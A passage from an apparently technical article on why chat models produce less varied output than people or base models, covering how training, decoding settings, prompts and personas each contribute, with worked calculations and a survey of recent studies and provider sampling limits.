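The chat models were worse on average than the base models in every family, but the base models were not reliable either. All three base models did badly on both targets with five unequal options, and on the 70/30 target, Llama's chat version did better than its base model (0.02 against 0.15).

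In this comparison, the base models saw three example questions and answers, while the chat models used their chat format. So Jang and colleagues ran a second experiment in which every model saw the same prompt. They subtracted the base model's weights from the tuned model's weights, multiplied the difference by a number, and added the result back to the base model. Multiplying by 0 gives the base model, 1 gives the released tuned model, and 1.25 moves the weights further in the same direction.

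| Share of the tuning update | OLMo 2, average error | Qwen2.5, average error | Qwen2.5, probability of top answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.236 | 0.198 | 0.59 |
| 0.25 | 0.234 | 0.248 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 0.254 | 0.291 | 0.64 |
| 0.75 | 0.274 | 0.379 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.317 | 0.459 | 0.85 |
| 1.25 | 0.410 | 0.519 | 0.95 |

Only the weights changed, and the probability of the top answer rose with the size of the update. This is the clearest evidence that the narrowing is in the learned distribution. For Qwen2.5, the chat format raised the error from 0.46 to 0.54, so the prompt contributed too. The result fits Cao and colleagues' finding that instruction tuning lowered entropy in Qwen2.5.

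Additional training does not always have this effect. Qwen2.5-Coder, which received trillions more tokens of pretraining but no instruction tuning, had an average error of 0.17, slightly lower than the base model's 0.20. In OLMo 2, the error rose at each stage of post-training, from 0.24 for the base model to 0.32 after SFT, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after reinforcement learning.

Chat models differ widely in how narrow they are. When Jang and colleagues asked for a random number from 1 to 100, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 47 all 200 times. GPT-5.4 gave 59 different numbers, and the most common, 73, made up only 11% of its replies. GPT-5.4 was still far from random, but its results suggest that post-training doesn't have to produce a single fixed answer.

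### Why a higher temperature adds nonsense

When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose A with a probability of 70% and B with 30%, it chose A in all 200 replies. The logit of A was 14.75 higher than that of B, which makes A about 2.5 million times as likely. A temperature of T divides this difference by T:

odds of A against B = e^(14.75 ÷ T)

At T = 2, the highest value that OpenAI's API allows, A is still about 1,600 times as likely as B. The temperature would have to be about 17 to reach odds of 7 to 3.

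A temperature that high would also make thousands of irrelevant tokens likely. Suppose the vocabulary contains 100,000 other tokens, each with a logit 30 below that of A. They are practically impossible at T = 1, but at T = 17 each would be about a sixth as likely as A, and together they would have more than 99.99% of the probability.

The same problem appears at ordinary temperatures when the most likely answer is less dominant. Suppose each US state is one token, and a chat model asked to name a state assigns 97% probability to one state, about 3% to the other 49 combined, and 0.01% to 100,000 invalid tokens combined.

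| Temperature | Favorite state | Other 49 states | Invalid tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 3% | 0.01% |
| 1.5 | 68% | 25% | 7% |
| 2 | 18% | 23% | 59% |

Each invalid token remains much less likely than any state, but invalid tokens outnumber the other 49 states by about 2,000 to 1. Raising the temperature from T = 1.5 to T = 2 even lowers those states' share, because the invalid tokens gain probability faster. Base models have the same problem, as Wu and Farnia's experiment at a temperature of about 1.9 showed, but a model that favors one answer more strongly needs a higher temperature to reach the same variety.

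Banayeeanzade and colleagues call this a failure of shape calibration. In their definition, a distribution has the right shape if each token's probability is proportional to the number of valid answers that begin with it. For the 50 states above, that means 2% each.

To test shape calibration, researchers asked chat models for lists of two, three or four random digits. Every such list is valid and should be equally likely, and the researchers could calculate each one's exact probability at any temperature without sampling. In OLMo 3 7B Instruct, a few lists were orders of magnitude more likely than the rest. Higher temperatures spread the probability over more lists, but invalid output grew even faster, and the trade-off got worse for longer lists.

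Banayeeanzade and colleagues also prove that variety falls exponentially with length under certain assumptions. One is that each token's probability is a constant fraction of that of the token ranked above it. If the ten digits hold the top ten ranks and must have 99% of the probability, this fraction can be at most 0.63. At 0.63, the digits' probabilities fall from 37% to 0.6%, and their effective number is 5.6 out of 10. For a list of four digits, the effective number is 5.6^4, or about 1,000 out of 10,000. Banayeeanzade and colleagues present the assumption as a convenient simplification, and real distributions need not decline so smoothly. If there were a large drop in probability between the tenth digit and the first invalid token, raising the temperature would produce far fewer invalid tokens.

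### What truncation can and cannot fix

Truncation can solve the problem in the US-state example, but only if the 50 states are the 50 most likely tokens. The decoder could then drop every other token, and a very high temperature would give each state a probability of nearly 2%. Banayeeanzade and colleagues call this condition order calibration, meaning that every valid token is at least as likely as every invalid one.

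In a test with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the decoder was given the number of valid tokens at each step, but not which ones, and it kept that many from the top of the ranking. For the US states, this produced fully valid and fully varied answers. The model had ranked the valid tokens above the invalid ones, so the usual truncation rules fell short there only because they cut in the wrong place. For lists of random digits, the same method often came close to full variety in the models tested. It did not when the digits also had to meet a condition on their sum, because some invalid tokens ranked above valid ones. An ordinary decoder doesn't have the number of valid tokens, which changes at every step, so no fixed top-k cutoff suits every context.

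For stories, valid and invalid tokens were mixed far down the ranking. Banayeeanzade and colleagues took stories by Qwen3.5-35B that began with "In" and forced the model to continue with many other tokens. The token at rank 201, "Obsidian", led to a good story set in Obsidian City, and "Darth", at rank 35,007, also led to a good story. But the token at rank 208 led to a story that began with the non-word "Ineeded". A cutoff low enough to include "Darth" would also allow thousands of bad continuations. A stricter one would drop good continuations at many steps, and these losses add up over a text. The valid and invalid labels are approximate, because another language model judged whether each story was acceptable and agreed with human judges 81% of the time.

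In another test, Banayeeanzade and colleagues compared the highest variety each decoder could reach while keeping at least 80% of its output valid. They tried many temperatures for each decoder. Their reference method restricted the first two tokens of each answer to those the judge had labeled valid.

| Decoder | Average distance in meaning between answers |
|---|---|
| Temperature alone | 0.25 |
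| Top-p | 0.25 |
| Min-p | 0.29 |
| Top-k | 0.33 |
| Only valid tokens for the first two steps | 0.40 |

Min-p drops every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the top token's. On average, top-k with a well-chosen temperature achieved about half the improvement of the reference method, so the choice of decoder can help. But results varied widely between prompts, and larger improvements than the reference method's may be possible, because it controlled only two tokens.

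Banayeeanzade and colleagues do not determine which training stage causes these faults. They found order miscalibration in base models too, so post-training can't be the only cause. Larger models ranked valid tokens slightly better on average, but they did not reliably keep more valid continuations under a strict cutoff.

### Changing the training

If the weights cause the low variety, different training should help. Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, studied a simple case to explain why lowering the temperature improves quality but raising it often fails to improve coverage. They conclude that raising and lowering the temperature both work well only if the model has already learned to cover the range of good answers. They therefore propose new training losses based on precision and recall, and report a better balance between the two than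 with ordinary cross-entropy training and an adjusted temperature. Their method changes the learned distribution, so the decoder has more good alternatives to choose from. The paper does not show how much variety an existing chat model could regain.

For chat models, the training data may matter as much as the loss. Karouzos and colleagues recommend using example answers from more than one or two models, but Instruct's example answers came from more sources than Think's, and it was still equally narrow after DPO. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that preference training also needs a different objective, such as one based on the forward KL instead of the mode-seeking reverse KL.

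*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) puts part of the blame on the people whose preferences developers use for training. When people compare two equally good answers, they tend to prefer the more familiar one. Zhang, Yu and colleagues call this typicality bias. They model it by adding a term to the reward that each answer earns during training:

reward = quality + α × ln(probability of the answer before preference training)

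Here α measures the strength of the bias. A common form of preference training maximizes the reward while a penalty of strength β keeps the model close to its starting point. The best distribution under that objective is the starting distribution multiplied by e^(reward ÷ β), so the new probability of an answer is proportional to

(old probability)^(1 + α/β) × e^(quality ÷ β)

Among equally good answers, this has the same effect as a low temperature applied to whole texts. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, for example, the exponent is 6. If the starting model named one city 5% of the time and another 2%, the first would go from 2.5 to 244 times as likely as the second. A small preference in the starting model would become a nearly fixed answer, much as West and Potts found with the number 7.

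The formula also gives another reason why raising the temperature is a poor remedy for low variety. Applying a temperature of 6 to whole texts would cancel the exponent and restore the original proportions among equally good answers. But it would also divide the quality term by 6, undoing most of what preference training had done to make bad answers less likely.

Typicality bias can't explain all of the narrowing. OLMo 3's Think model lost most of its variety during SFT, before any preference training. Mistral's chat model had no reinforcement learning from human preferences, according to its developers, but still did much worse than its base model in Jang and colleagues' test. The bias could have entered indirectly if the example answers came from models that had already had preference training.

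### Changing the prompt

Zhang, Yu and colleagues propose a remedy, verbalized sampling, that requires no training. For example, the user asks for five jokes about coffee with a probability for each, instead of asking for one joke. The researchers argue that the most typical reply to a request for one joke is a particular joke, while the most typical reply to a request for a distribution is a list whose variety resembles what the model learned in pretraining. They report that verbalized sampling increased diversity in creative writing by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 compared with asking directly. The decoder and weights stay the same, but the new prompt makes the model sample from a different part of its learned distribution.

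Jang and colleagues found a similar contrast in GPT-4o. When the model gave one draw per reply, its average error on five distributions stated in the prompt was 0.52. Telling it about its bias, giving it examples or asking it to reason step by step lowered the error only to between 0.43 and 0.50, or not at all. When the model listed 20 draws in one reply or stated the probabilities, the error fell to 0.03. This was an easy test, since the model could repeat the probabilities from the prompt.

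For an even choice among the numbers 1 to 5, the error fell from 0.60 when the model listed one item per reply to 0.24 with two and 0.00 with five. When its earlier choices are in context, the model can balance the next one against them, which it can't do across separate replies.

But GPT-4o wrote its balanced lists of 20 in nearly the same order every time, so a program that took the first item from each list would still get almost no variety. To get random draws, the program has to pick an item from the list at random or sample from the probabilities the model writes out.

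## How can one tell which of the two is responsible?

Anyone who can read a model's probabilities, or draw ancestral samples from it, can measure both gaps directly. The test has five steps.

1. Fix the prompt word for word, including any system prompt, and choose the reference distribution and the measure of variety. It's best to do this before seeing any output.
2. Find the learned distribution by reading the model's probability for each possible answer or by drawing many ancestral samples.
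3. Subtract the variety of the learned distribution from that of the reference to get the model gap.
4. Collect output with the decoder settings that users actually get, and subtract its variety from that of the learned distribution to get the decoding gap.
5. Repeat all this with other prompts, because a single prompt may be unusual.

Reading probabilities works well for short answers from a fixed list. The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, including the end marker's. Without the end marker, the product for "New York" would also include answers such as "New York City". For stories and other long texts, sampling is the only practical method.

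### One question worked through

Suppose 40% of people answer A to a survey question, 35% answer B and 25% answer C. A model assigns these answers probabilities of 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15, and a company runs it at a temperature of 0.5.

| | A | B | C | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 1.56 |
| Model's probabilities | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 1.41 |
| Output at T = 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 1.04 |

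The output has 0.52 bits less entropy than the human answers. The model gap is 0.15 bits, or 29% of the loss, and the decoding gap is 0.37 bits, or 71%. Raising the temperature to 1 would close the decoding gap without retraining.

But the same decoder would have done much less damage to a better model. If the model had matched people exactly, a temperature of 0.5 would have lowered the entropy only from 1.56 to 1.49 bits, because sharpening removes less from a nearly even distribution. Retraining the model to match people while keeping the temperature at 0.5 would therefore recover 0.45 bits, or 87% of the loss. Changing only the decoder would recover 71%. The two percentages add up to more than 100 because each fault makes the other worse, so the 71% doesn't mean that retraining could recover only 29%.

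Adding up the gaps across prompts is safer than averaging the percentages. Suppose that on a second question the model gap is −0.05 bits and the decoding gap is 0.07 bits. The total loss is only 0.02 bits, so the model's share is −250%, and averaging this with 29% gives about −110%, which is meaningless. Adding the gaps gives a model gap of 0.10 bits out of a total loss of 0.54, or 19%. Reporting the two questions separately is still useful, because the sum doesn't show that the model was too varied on the second.

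### The split depends on the measure

The next table applies other measures of variety to the same three distributions. Computing variance requires assigning a number to each answer, and the result depends on which answer gets which number.

| Measure | People | Model | Output at T = 0.5 | Model's share of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy (bits) | 1.56 | 1.41 | 1.04 | 29% |
| Effective number of answers | 2.95 | 2.65 | 2.05 | 33% |
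| Variance, if A = 1, B = 2, C = 3 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.33 | 29% |
| Variance, if B = 1, A = 2, C = 3 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 47% |
| Variance, if A = 1, C = 2, B = 3 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.68 | below zero |
| Number of answers that can occur | 3 | 3 | 3 | no loss |

In the fifth row, the model has more variance than people do because it gives less probability to the middle answer, C. The decoder therefore accounts for more than 100% of the loss. In the last row, nothing is lost because every answer remains possible even at a low temperature.

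All of these measures are valid. The last one is needed to find out whether a minority opinion can ever appear, and the variance to find out how far apart the answers are. But a researcher who chose the measure after seeing the results could blame whichever cause they liked.

Measures for whole texts differ even more, because some count different wordings as variety and others count different meanings. Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, asked crowdworkers to write sets of replies with highly varied wording. Some sets also varied a lot in content, while others varied little. For the question "So what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?", a set with little variety in content included "Not much" and "It was pretty dull". Human raters could distinguish the two kinds of set, but a common measure, the share of distinct word sequences,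 could not.

The same measure closely followed changes in temperature when a language model wrote the replies. Tevet and Berant concluded that decoder settings mostly change the form of a text and have less effect on its content. If so, the decoder will tend to appear responsible for more of the loss of variety when variety is measured by wording than when it is measured by meaning.

### Small samples hide rare answers

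An answer with a probability of 5% has a 36% chance of not appearing in 20 samples (0.95^20). Getting that chance below 5% takes 59 samples, or 299 for an answer with a probability of 1%. If an answer never appears in n samples, its probability is probably below 3/n. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave Jang and colleagues the same number 200 times, so the chance of any other reply was probably below about 1.5% under the settings they used.

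Small samples also make entropy look lower than it is, because any answer missing from the sample counts as impossible. With K possible answers and n samples, the estimate is too low by about (K − 1) ÷ (2n) nats on average. For the three-answer question and 20 samples, that is 0.05 nats, or 0.07 bits, nearly half of the model gap. Random error is a bigger problem. The typical error in the model's estimated entropy is about 0.15 bits with 20 samples, as large as the entire model gap, and about 0.05 bits with 200.

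The formula underestimates entropy when there are more possible answers than samples. A model that chose evenly among 1,000 cities would have an entropy of about 10 bits, but the formula gives at most about 4.3 bits for 20 samples, even if they are all different. Comparing those 20 samples with the answers of 1,000 people would make the model look narrow, even though its answers might be more varied than theirs.

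Using equally large samples from people and the model removes much of this error. Some remains because a small sample usually misses more of the wider distribution, which tends to make the estimated gap too small. Reading the model's exact probabilities avoids sampling error for the learned distribution, but not for the human answers.

### Probabilities, samples and stated distributions

Many researchers who study multiple-choice answers look only at the probabilities of the first token, and rescale those of the letters A, B and C to add up to 1. This can mislead if the model rarely begins its answer with a letter. Suppose the three letters together have only 10% of the probability, with 9.5% on A. After rescaling, A has 95%. But the other 90% of answers begin with words such as "I" or "Personally", and most of them may go on to choose B.

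*Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) cites earlier research which found that the first-token probabilities of instruction-tuned models often don't match the answers these models give in text. It also cites evidence that the order and labels of the options strongly affect the answers. A researcher can check for the mismatch by sampling full answers, grouping them by the option they choose, and comparing each option's share with its first-token probability.

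With models that reason before answering, even correct first-token probabilities can be misleading. Suppose half of a model's reasoning texts lead to A and half to B, and the model then assigns a probability of 99% to whichever answer it has reached. The answer distribution after any one reasoning text has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, but A and B are equally common across many samples, so the overall entropy is 1 bit. To measure the learned distribution of such a model, one has to sample the reasoning as well as the answer.

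Another approach is to ask the model to state the percentages. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) told three open chat models to answer questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, as a typical member of a given country. They then compared the stated percentages with the probabilities of the option letters. The most likely answer differed between the two methods on 37% of questions.

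The spread also differed. Average entropy was 0.77 for people, 0.83 to 0.87 for the stated percentages, and 0.17 to 0.51 for the letter probabilities. The model gap is therefore large when calculated from the letter probabilities and slightly negative when calculated from the stated percentages. Only the letter probabilities (or, better, full sampled answers) belong in the test, because they come from the prompt that asks for an answer. Asking for percentages is a different prompt, which tests how well the model can describe opinions. Similarly, GPT-4o could state a 70/30 split that it didn't follow when choosing.

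A flat stated distribution can also match a population by accident. When Liu and colleagues asked OLMo 3.1 for percentages without naming a country, Mongolians' answers were the second closest match to the model's percentages among 66 countries and regions. The model had seen almost no Mongolian text, and Liu and colleagues attribute the match to Mongolians' answers being spread almost evenly over the options.

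Liu and colleagues say the answer with the highest stated percentage is sometimes one the model never outputs. This is true only under greedy decoding, which they assume. They also propose a weighted average of the stated percentages and the letter probabilities. Across six models and three surveys, the most likely answer under this weighted average matched that of the letter probabilities 95.6% of the time on average, compared with 71.6% for the stated percentages, and the weighted average was only slightly further from the human answers. But a model doesn't sample from this weighted average when it answers, so it can't stand in for the learned distribution.

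### Settings that the software adds

Samples from an open model are often not ancestral samples, even when the researcher never asked for truncation. By default, vLLM, a program for running open models, applies the sampling settings that the model's developer recommends in generation_config.json. For Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, that file sets a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.9, according to Together AI's *Where can I locate the default parameter values for a specific model?* (2025).

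For the survey question above, these settings would remove answer C and leave an entropy of 0.84 bits. A researcher who mistook this output for the learned distribution would calculate a model gap of 0.72 bits, almost five times the true gap.

In a more extreme case from March 2025, vLLM (2025) traced a user's problem with Qwen2.5-VL, a model that handles both images and text, to a file that set top-p to 0.001 and top-k to 1. With these settings the program can only pick the most probable token, so raising the temperature has no effect. A user could easily conclude that the model itself has only one answer.

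Version 4 of Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running models, used greedy decoding unless the user or the model's file turned on sampling, which by default kept only the 50 most probable tokens. For version 5, Hugging Face's *Generation* refers users to a guide on inspecting a particular model's defaults.

To get ancestral samples, a researcher should explicitly turn sampling on, set temperature and top-p to 1, and turn off top-k, min-p and any penalty for repeated words. Starting a vLLM server with the option "--generation-config vllm" stops the model's generation config file from changing vLLM's defaults.

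A short test can confirm that the settings work. If the model gives a token a probability of 5% and the token never appears in 200 samples, the decoder is almost certainly removing it, since this would happen by chance in only about one in 28,500 such tests. The test must use the model's original probabilities. Some software reports probabilities after applying the temperature, which a user can detect by changing the temperature and checking whether the reported values change.

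### When a provider hides the probabilities

Outsiders can no longer run the full test on many of the leading commercial models. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra does not accept a custom temperature or top-p and does not return token log probabilities. The same limits apply to the other GPT-6 models whenever they reason before answering, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*. Users can turn reasoning off in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol.

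Google (2026) deprecated temperature, top-p and top-k in July 2026. Its interface ignores these settings for Gemini 3.6 Flash and will return an error if they are used with future generations of models. Google advises developers who want more predictable output to write explicit rules into the system instructions. Those rules change the learned distribution, whereas lowering the temperature changed only the decoding.

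Recent Gemini models no longer return log probabilities either. J_Kvt asked about this on Google's developer forum, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, and was told that the removal from the 3.x models was intended. Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them, but since September 2026 Google has limited the 2.5 models to existing users.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 returns an error if a developer sets a temperature or top-p other than the default, according to LiteLLM, a tool for sending requests to many providers. Its reasoning is always on, and Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* states that developers can't supply the beginning of an answer for the model to continue. Google has also removed this option, so outsiders can't make these models start with a rare word and see whether a good answer follows. Moonshot AI, a Chinese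 developer, fixes both the temperature and the top-p (0.95) of its Kimi K2.6.

An ignored setting is more dangerous than an error. If a researcher tries five temperatures on Gemini 3.6 Flash, all five sets of output come from the same distribution, so temperature will seem to have no effect on the model's variety. OpenRouter, another service that passes on requests, also ignores temperature, top-p and top-k settings for Claude 5 Sonnet, according to its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*.

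Differences in variety between models may also come partly from their decoders when an experiment's temperature setting doesn't apply to all of them. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė requested a temperature of 0.7 from the newer models in their survey experiment, but left the GPT-5 and GPT-6 models, and any others that reject the setting, at the provider's default. By Google's account, the request would have had no effect on Gemini 3.6 Flash either.

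Outsiders can always measure the total gap between the reference and the output, but to divide it between decoding and the learned distribution, they need to know something about the decoder. For example, if one answer makes up 90% of the output and another 10%, the model may have learned probabilities of 90% and 10% and been sampled at a temperature of 1, or learned 60% and 40% and been sampled at about 0.18.

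If the decoding settings are known, they limit how much of the low variety the decoder can explain. Suppose the temperature is 1, the only truncation is a top-p of 0.95, and each answer is a single token with no reasoning before it. The decoder then removes at most 5% of the probability. An answer that makes up 90% of the output must have a learned probability of at least 85.5% (0.90 × 0.95), so the decoder can't be the main reason it dominates.

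That conclusion does not follow under a top-k cutoff when there are many plausible answers. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* lists defaults of temperature 1.0, top-p 0.95 and top-k 64. If a model with these settings spread its probability evenly over 500 one-token cities, users would see only 64 of them. A researcher might mistake the outputs for ancestral samples because the temperature is 1.0.

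Decoder settings can sometimes be inferred from a model's outputs. *Stealing the Decoding Algorithms of Language Models* (Naseh, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) showed this for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-Neo, but its method also needs some of the model's original probabilities.

Some commercial models still return token probabilities, and Liu and colleagues obtained them from GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The number returned may be limited, however. The code of AI SDK, a toolkit for developers, allows at most 20 tokens per position from OpenAI's interface, which is enough for a multiple-choice question but not for a request to name a random city. Researchers can also run open models on their own computers and set the decoder as they like, but the split they find between decoding and the learned distribution may not apply to a closed model with different training.

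Decision models, a new kind of product, are another source of probabilities. They return a probability for each possible answer instead of text. OpenAI made its decision model, based on GPT-6 Luna, generally available in October 2026. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested it and 13 others on a survey of Lithuanian employees.

The user needs a rule to turn these probabilities into one answer, and applying that rule is another decoding step. Suppose the probabilities are 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15 for the answers 1, 2 and 3. Taking the most probable answer always gives 1, and rounding the average of 1.6 always gives 2. Only a random draw preserves the model's variety. In the Lithuanian survey, the probabilities averaged over all respondents were much closer to the spread of human answers than the rounded answers were, so rounding had removed variety that the models' probabilities contained.

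These probabilities don't necessarily describe a chat model of the same name. In Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's experiment, the chat models answered all 68 questions in one text, so each answer could depend on earlier ones, while the decision models returned a separate distribution for each question. The requests also differed in language and format. Before using a decision model's probabilities as the learned distribution, a researcher should compare them with many answers sampled from the chat version, using the same question in the same words.

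## Why do simulated survey respondents vary too little?

A simulated survey respondent is a language model that answers a questionnaire as if it were a particular person. The researcher prompts the model with a persona, a short description that often uses the age, education, religion and other details of someone who took part in a real survey, and repeats this with hundreds or thousands of personas. Companies sell the answers as a fast and cheap alternative to interviews, and social scientists use them to try out questionnaires.

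Simulated respondents are often based on real people who answered the same questions, so a loss of variety is easy to measure. Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, built personas from 14 facts about each of 2,012 World Values Survey participants in Singapore. GPT-5.4 answered 27 questions about immigration and ethics 30 times for each persona. On average, the standard deviation of its answers was 24% of the human figure when each request contained only a few questions, and 23% when one request contained all of them. For any one question, 24% of the human standard deviation is about 6% of the human variance. On eight questions, including whether theft or terrorism can ever be justified, practically all the model's answers were identical.

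Researchers disagree about the cause. The decoder, the training and the persona could each narrow the answers, and they can affect variation between groups differently from variation within groups.

### Variance within and between groups

The law of total variance splits the variance of any set of answers into two parts:

total variance = average variance within the groups + variance of the group averages

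Suppose two groups of equal size answer "yes" 60% and 70% of the time, and a model has learned these percentages exactly. If "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0, the variance within a group is the share of "yes" times the share of "no". That gives 0.24 for the first group and 0.21 for the second, an average of 0.225. Each group's average is 0.05 from the overall average of 0.65, so the variance between groups is 0.05², or 0.0025. The total variance is 0.2275, and about 99% of it is within the groups.

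The table shows how lower temperatures change the output of this model and of a model that has correctly learned that one group answers "yes" 40% of the time and another 60%.

| Learned shares of "yes" | Decoder | Shares in the output | Variance within groups | Variance between groups | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 70% | Ancestral sampling | 60% and 70% | 0.225 | 0.0025 | 0.2275 |
| 60% and 70% | T = 0.5 | 69% and 84% | 0.172 | 0.006 | 0.178 |
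| 60% and 70% | Greedy | 100% and 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 40% and 60% | Ancestral sampling | 40% and 60% | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| 40% and 60% | T = 0.5 | 31% and 69% | 0.213 | 0.037 | 0.25 |
| 40% and 60% | Greedy | 0% and 100% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With the 60% and 70% groups, greedy decoding removes all the variety from a perfectly accurate model. With the 40% and 60% groups, the total variance and the overall share of "yes" answers stay the same at every temperature, so a researcher who checked only those would find nothing wrong. But greedy decoding turns each group into a stereotype, because everyone in one group gives the same answer and everyone in the other gives the opposite answer.

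### How much of the loss comes from decoding?

Decoding alone could therefore produce both uniform answers and stereotyped groups. In several studies, however, the answers varied too little even though decoding changed the model's distribution little or not at all. Lam and colleagues sampled GPT-5.4, a post-trained model, at a temperature of 1. Unless OpenAI truncated the distribution, the model's own probabilities must have been very narrow.

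In *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, Li, Li and Qiu (2025) read the models' answer probabilities directly instead of sampling answers. They tested GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 3.1 Instruct, all post-trained, on two questions from a 2020 American election survey, using 395 personas that combined sex, race, education and religion. For each persona, they calculated the chance that an answer drawn from the model's probabilities would match the answer of a random member of the same group. The table gives the averages, weighted to represent the US population.

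| | Immigration question | Abortion question |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of each group's answers | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| The four models | 0.55 | 0.44 to 0.49 |
| Always the group's most common answer | 0.59 | 0.56 |

On the immigration question, all four models scored higher than an exact copy would, which is possible on this measure only if a model's probabilities are more concentrated than people's answers. About 55% of the survey's respondents favored letting unauthorized immigrants qualify for citizenship if they met certain requirements, so a model that chose this option for every persona would also have scored about 0.55.

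Two other groups of researchers varied the temperature. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) asked Phi-3-mini-instruct, a small chat model, 193 questions from the World Values Survey. They prompted it to answer as a German, a woman, a conservative or a member of one of seven other groups. On a scale where the lowest and highest answers are 1 apart, raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1 increased the average variance from 0.068 to 0.078, still below the human level. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.6 therefore removes only about 13% of the model's variance.

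Part of that remaining variance came from the order of the answer options rather than from opinions. The model favored options near the end of the list, so Williams and colleagues reversed the order in half of the samples. The average answer differed by about 0.2 between the two orders. By the law of total variance, this difference adds 0.1², or about 0.01, to the variance of the combined samples, which is about an eighth of the total.

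Changing the training had a larger effect than changing the temperature. OpinionGPT is a version of Phi-3 with a separate add-on for each group, and each add-on was trained on posts from Reddit forums where members of that group answer questions. At T = 1, its average variance was 0.112, and its answers often varied more than those of the real groups. Some of the difference from the ordinary Phi-3 came from the prompt, because OpinionGPT received no persona.

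In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025) tried much higher temperatures, from 0.5 to 4, with various truncation settings. They simulated nine laboratory experiments on business decisions, such as how much stock to order, so their results may not carry over to opinion surveys. For an instruction-tuned Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, the best settings reduced the Wasserstein distance between the simulated and human answers by 12% to 76%, depending on the experiment. This distance is the average amount the answers would have to move for the two distributions to match.

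These improvements show that changing the decoder can correct some of the mismatch, but not that the decoder caused it. In one experiment, the model needed a temperature of 3 to do as well as a larger model at its default settings, and in another it needed 3.5 or 4. At such temperatures, a negative decoding gap offsets a positive model gap. But above a temperature of 1.5, the share of simulations that produced usable answers often fell sharply, and Zhang and colleagues left failed simulations out of the comparison. The best settings also differed between experiments, and finding them required the human answers that the simulation was supposed to replace.

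### What the persona changes

The persona is part of the prompt, so it is a third possible cause of low or high variety, alongside the weights and the decoder.

In *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?*, Lee and Wang (2026) gave Llama 3.1 70B a six-item questionnaire about how much a person insists on finding the best option. Each item had five possible answers. Without a persona, the entropy of the model's answers averaged 1.24 bits, compared with 2.20 for people and a maximum of 2.32. When each prompt included one real person's answers to a personality questionnaire, the entropy rose to 2.01 bits. The temperature was the model's default of 0.8 in both cases. They call the model untuned because they did not train it for the task, but they don't specify whether it was a base or a chat version.

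Variance would not have shown this improvement. Without a persona, the model gave the middle answer 60% of the time and one of the two extreme answers the rest of the time, never the second or fourth. If it had chosen each extreme 20% of the time, the variance would have been 1.6, not far below the 2.0 of an even spread over all five answers.

The temperature of 0.8 explains little of the missing entropy. For a 60/20/20 split, raising it to 1 would add less than 0.1 bits. Truncation might explain more, since a top-p setting in the software could have removed the second and fourth answers if they were unlikely. Lee and Wang also raised the temperature of three models by 0.2 and 0.4. This made the simulated correlations between questionnaires less like the human ones, but they did not measure variety in that test.

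The rise to 2.01 bits could have occurred without any simulated person becoming less predictable. The answers without a persona all came from the same prompt, while the answers with personas came from 40 different ones. Pooling 40 personas could produce a wide spread even if each persona always gave the same answer. The simulated population had nearly the right spread, but the personas seem not to have differed from one another in the same ways as the real people. When Lee and Wang tried eight questionnaires as the source of the persona, the correlation between the simulated and real scores on the six-item questionnaire averaged −0.02.

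This may also explain why personas had the opposite effect in Williams and colleagues' experiment, reducing variance below that of the model without a persona. All 500 answers for a group came from the same short label, such as "a person that identifies as male". Differences between prompts therefore couldn't add variety within a group, and the label could only change how much the model's answers to a single prompt varied.

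Giving personas more detail doesn't reliably solve the problem. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation*, tested 11 post-trained models on questions about political parties, immigration, religion and a stock collapse, without varying the decoder. Adding facts to the personas generally helped the models predict individual answers, with diminishing returns, but sometimes made the overall distribution less accurate. Adding more simulated people reduced random error but didn't remove the bias, and the match with the real population stopped improving at around 50 to 100 simulated people.

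### When the persona explains too much

Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, measured both parts of the variance with much more detailed personas. They described 14,000 participants in the European Social Survey using 31 attributes each, including their country, health, income and 21 personal values. Two post-trained models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini, answered 15 questions for each persona. The researchers then used regression to calculate how much of the variance in the answers was predictable from the attributes. The table gives the results as shares of the human variance.

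| | Predictable from the persona | Not predictable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.192 | 0.808 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.617 | 0.255 | 0.872 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.468 | 0.147 | 0.615 |

GPT-5-mini's answers had 2.4 times as much predictable variance as people's answers, but only 18% as much unpredictable variance. Suchecki and Florès call this over-determination, meaning that the persona determines the simulated answer far more strongly than the same facts determine a real person's answer.

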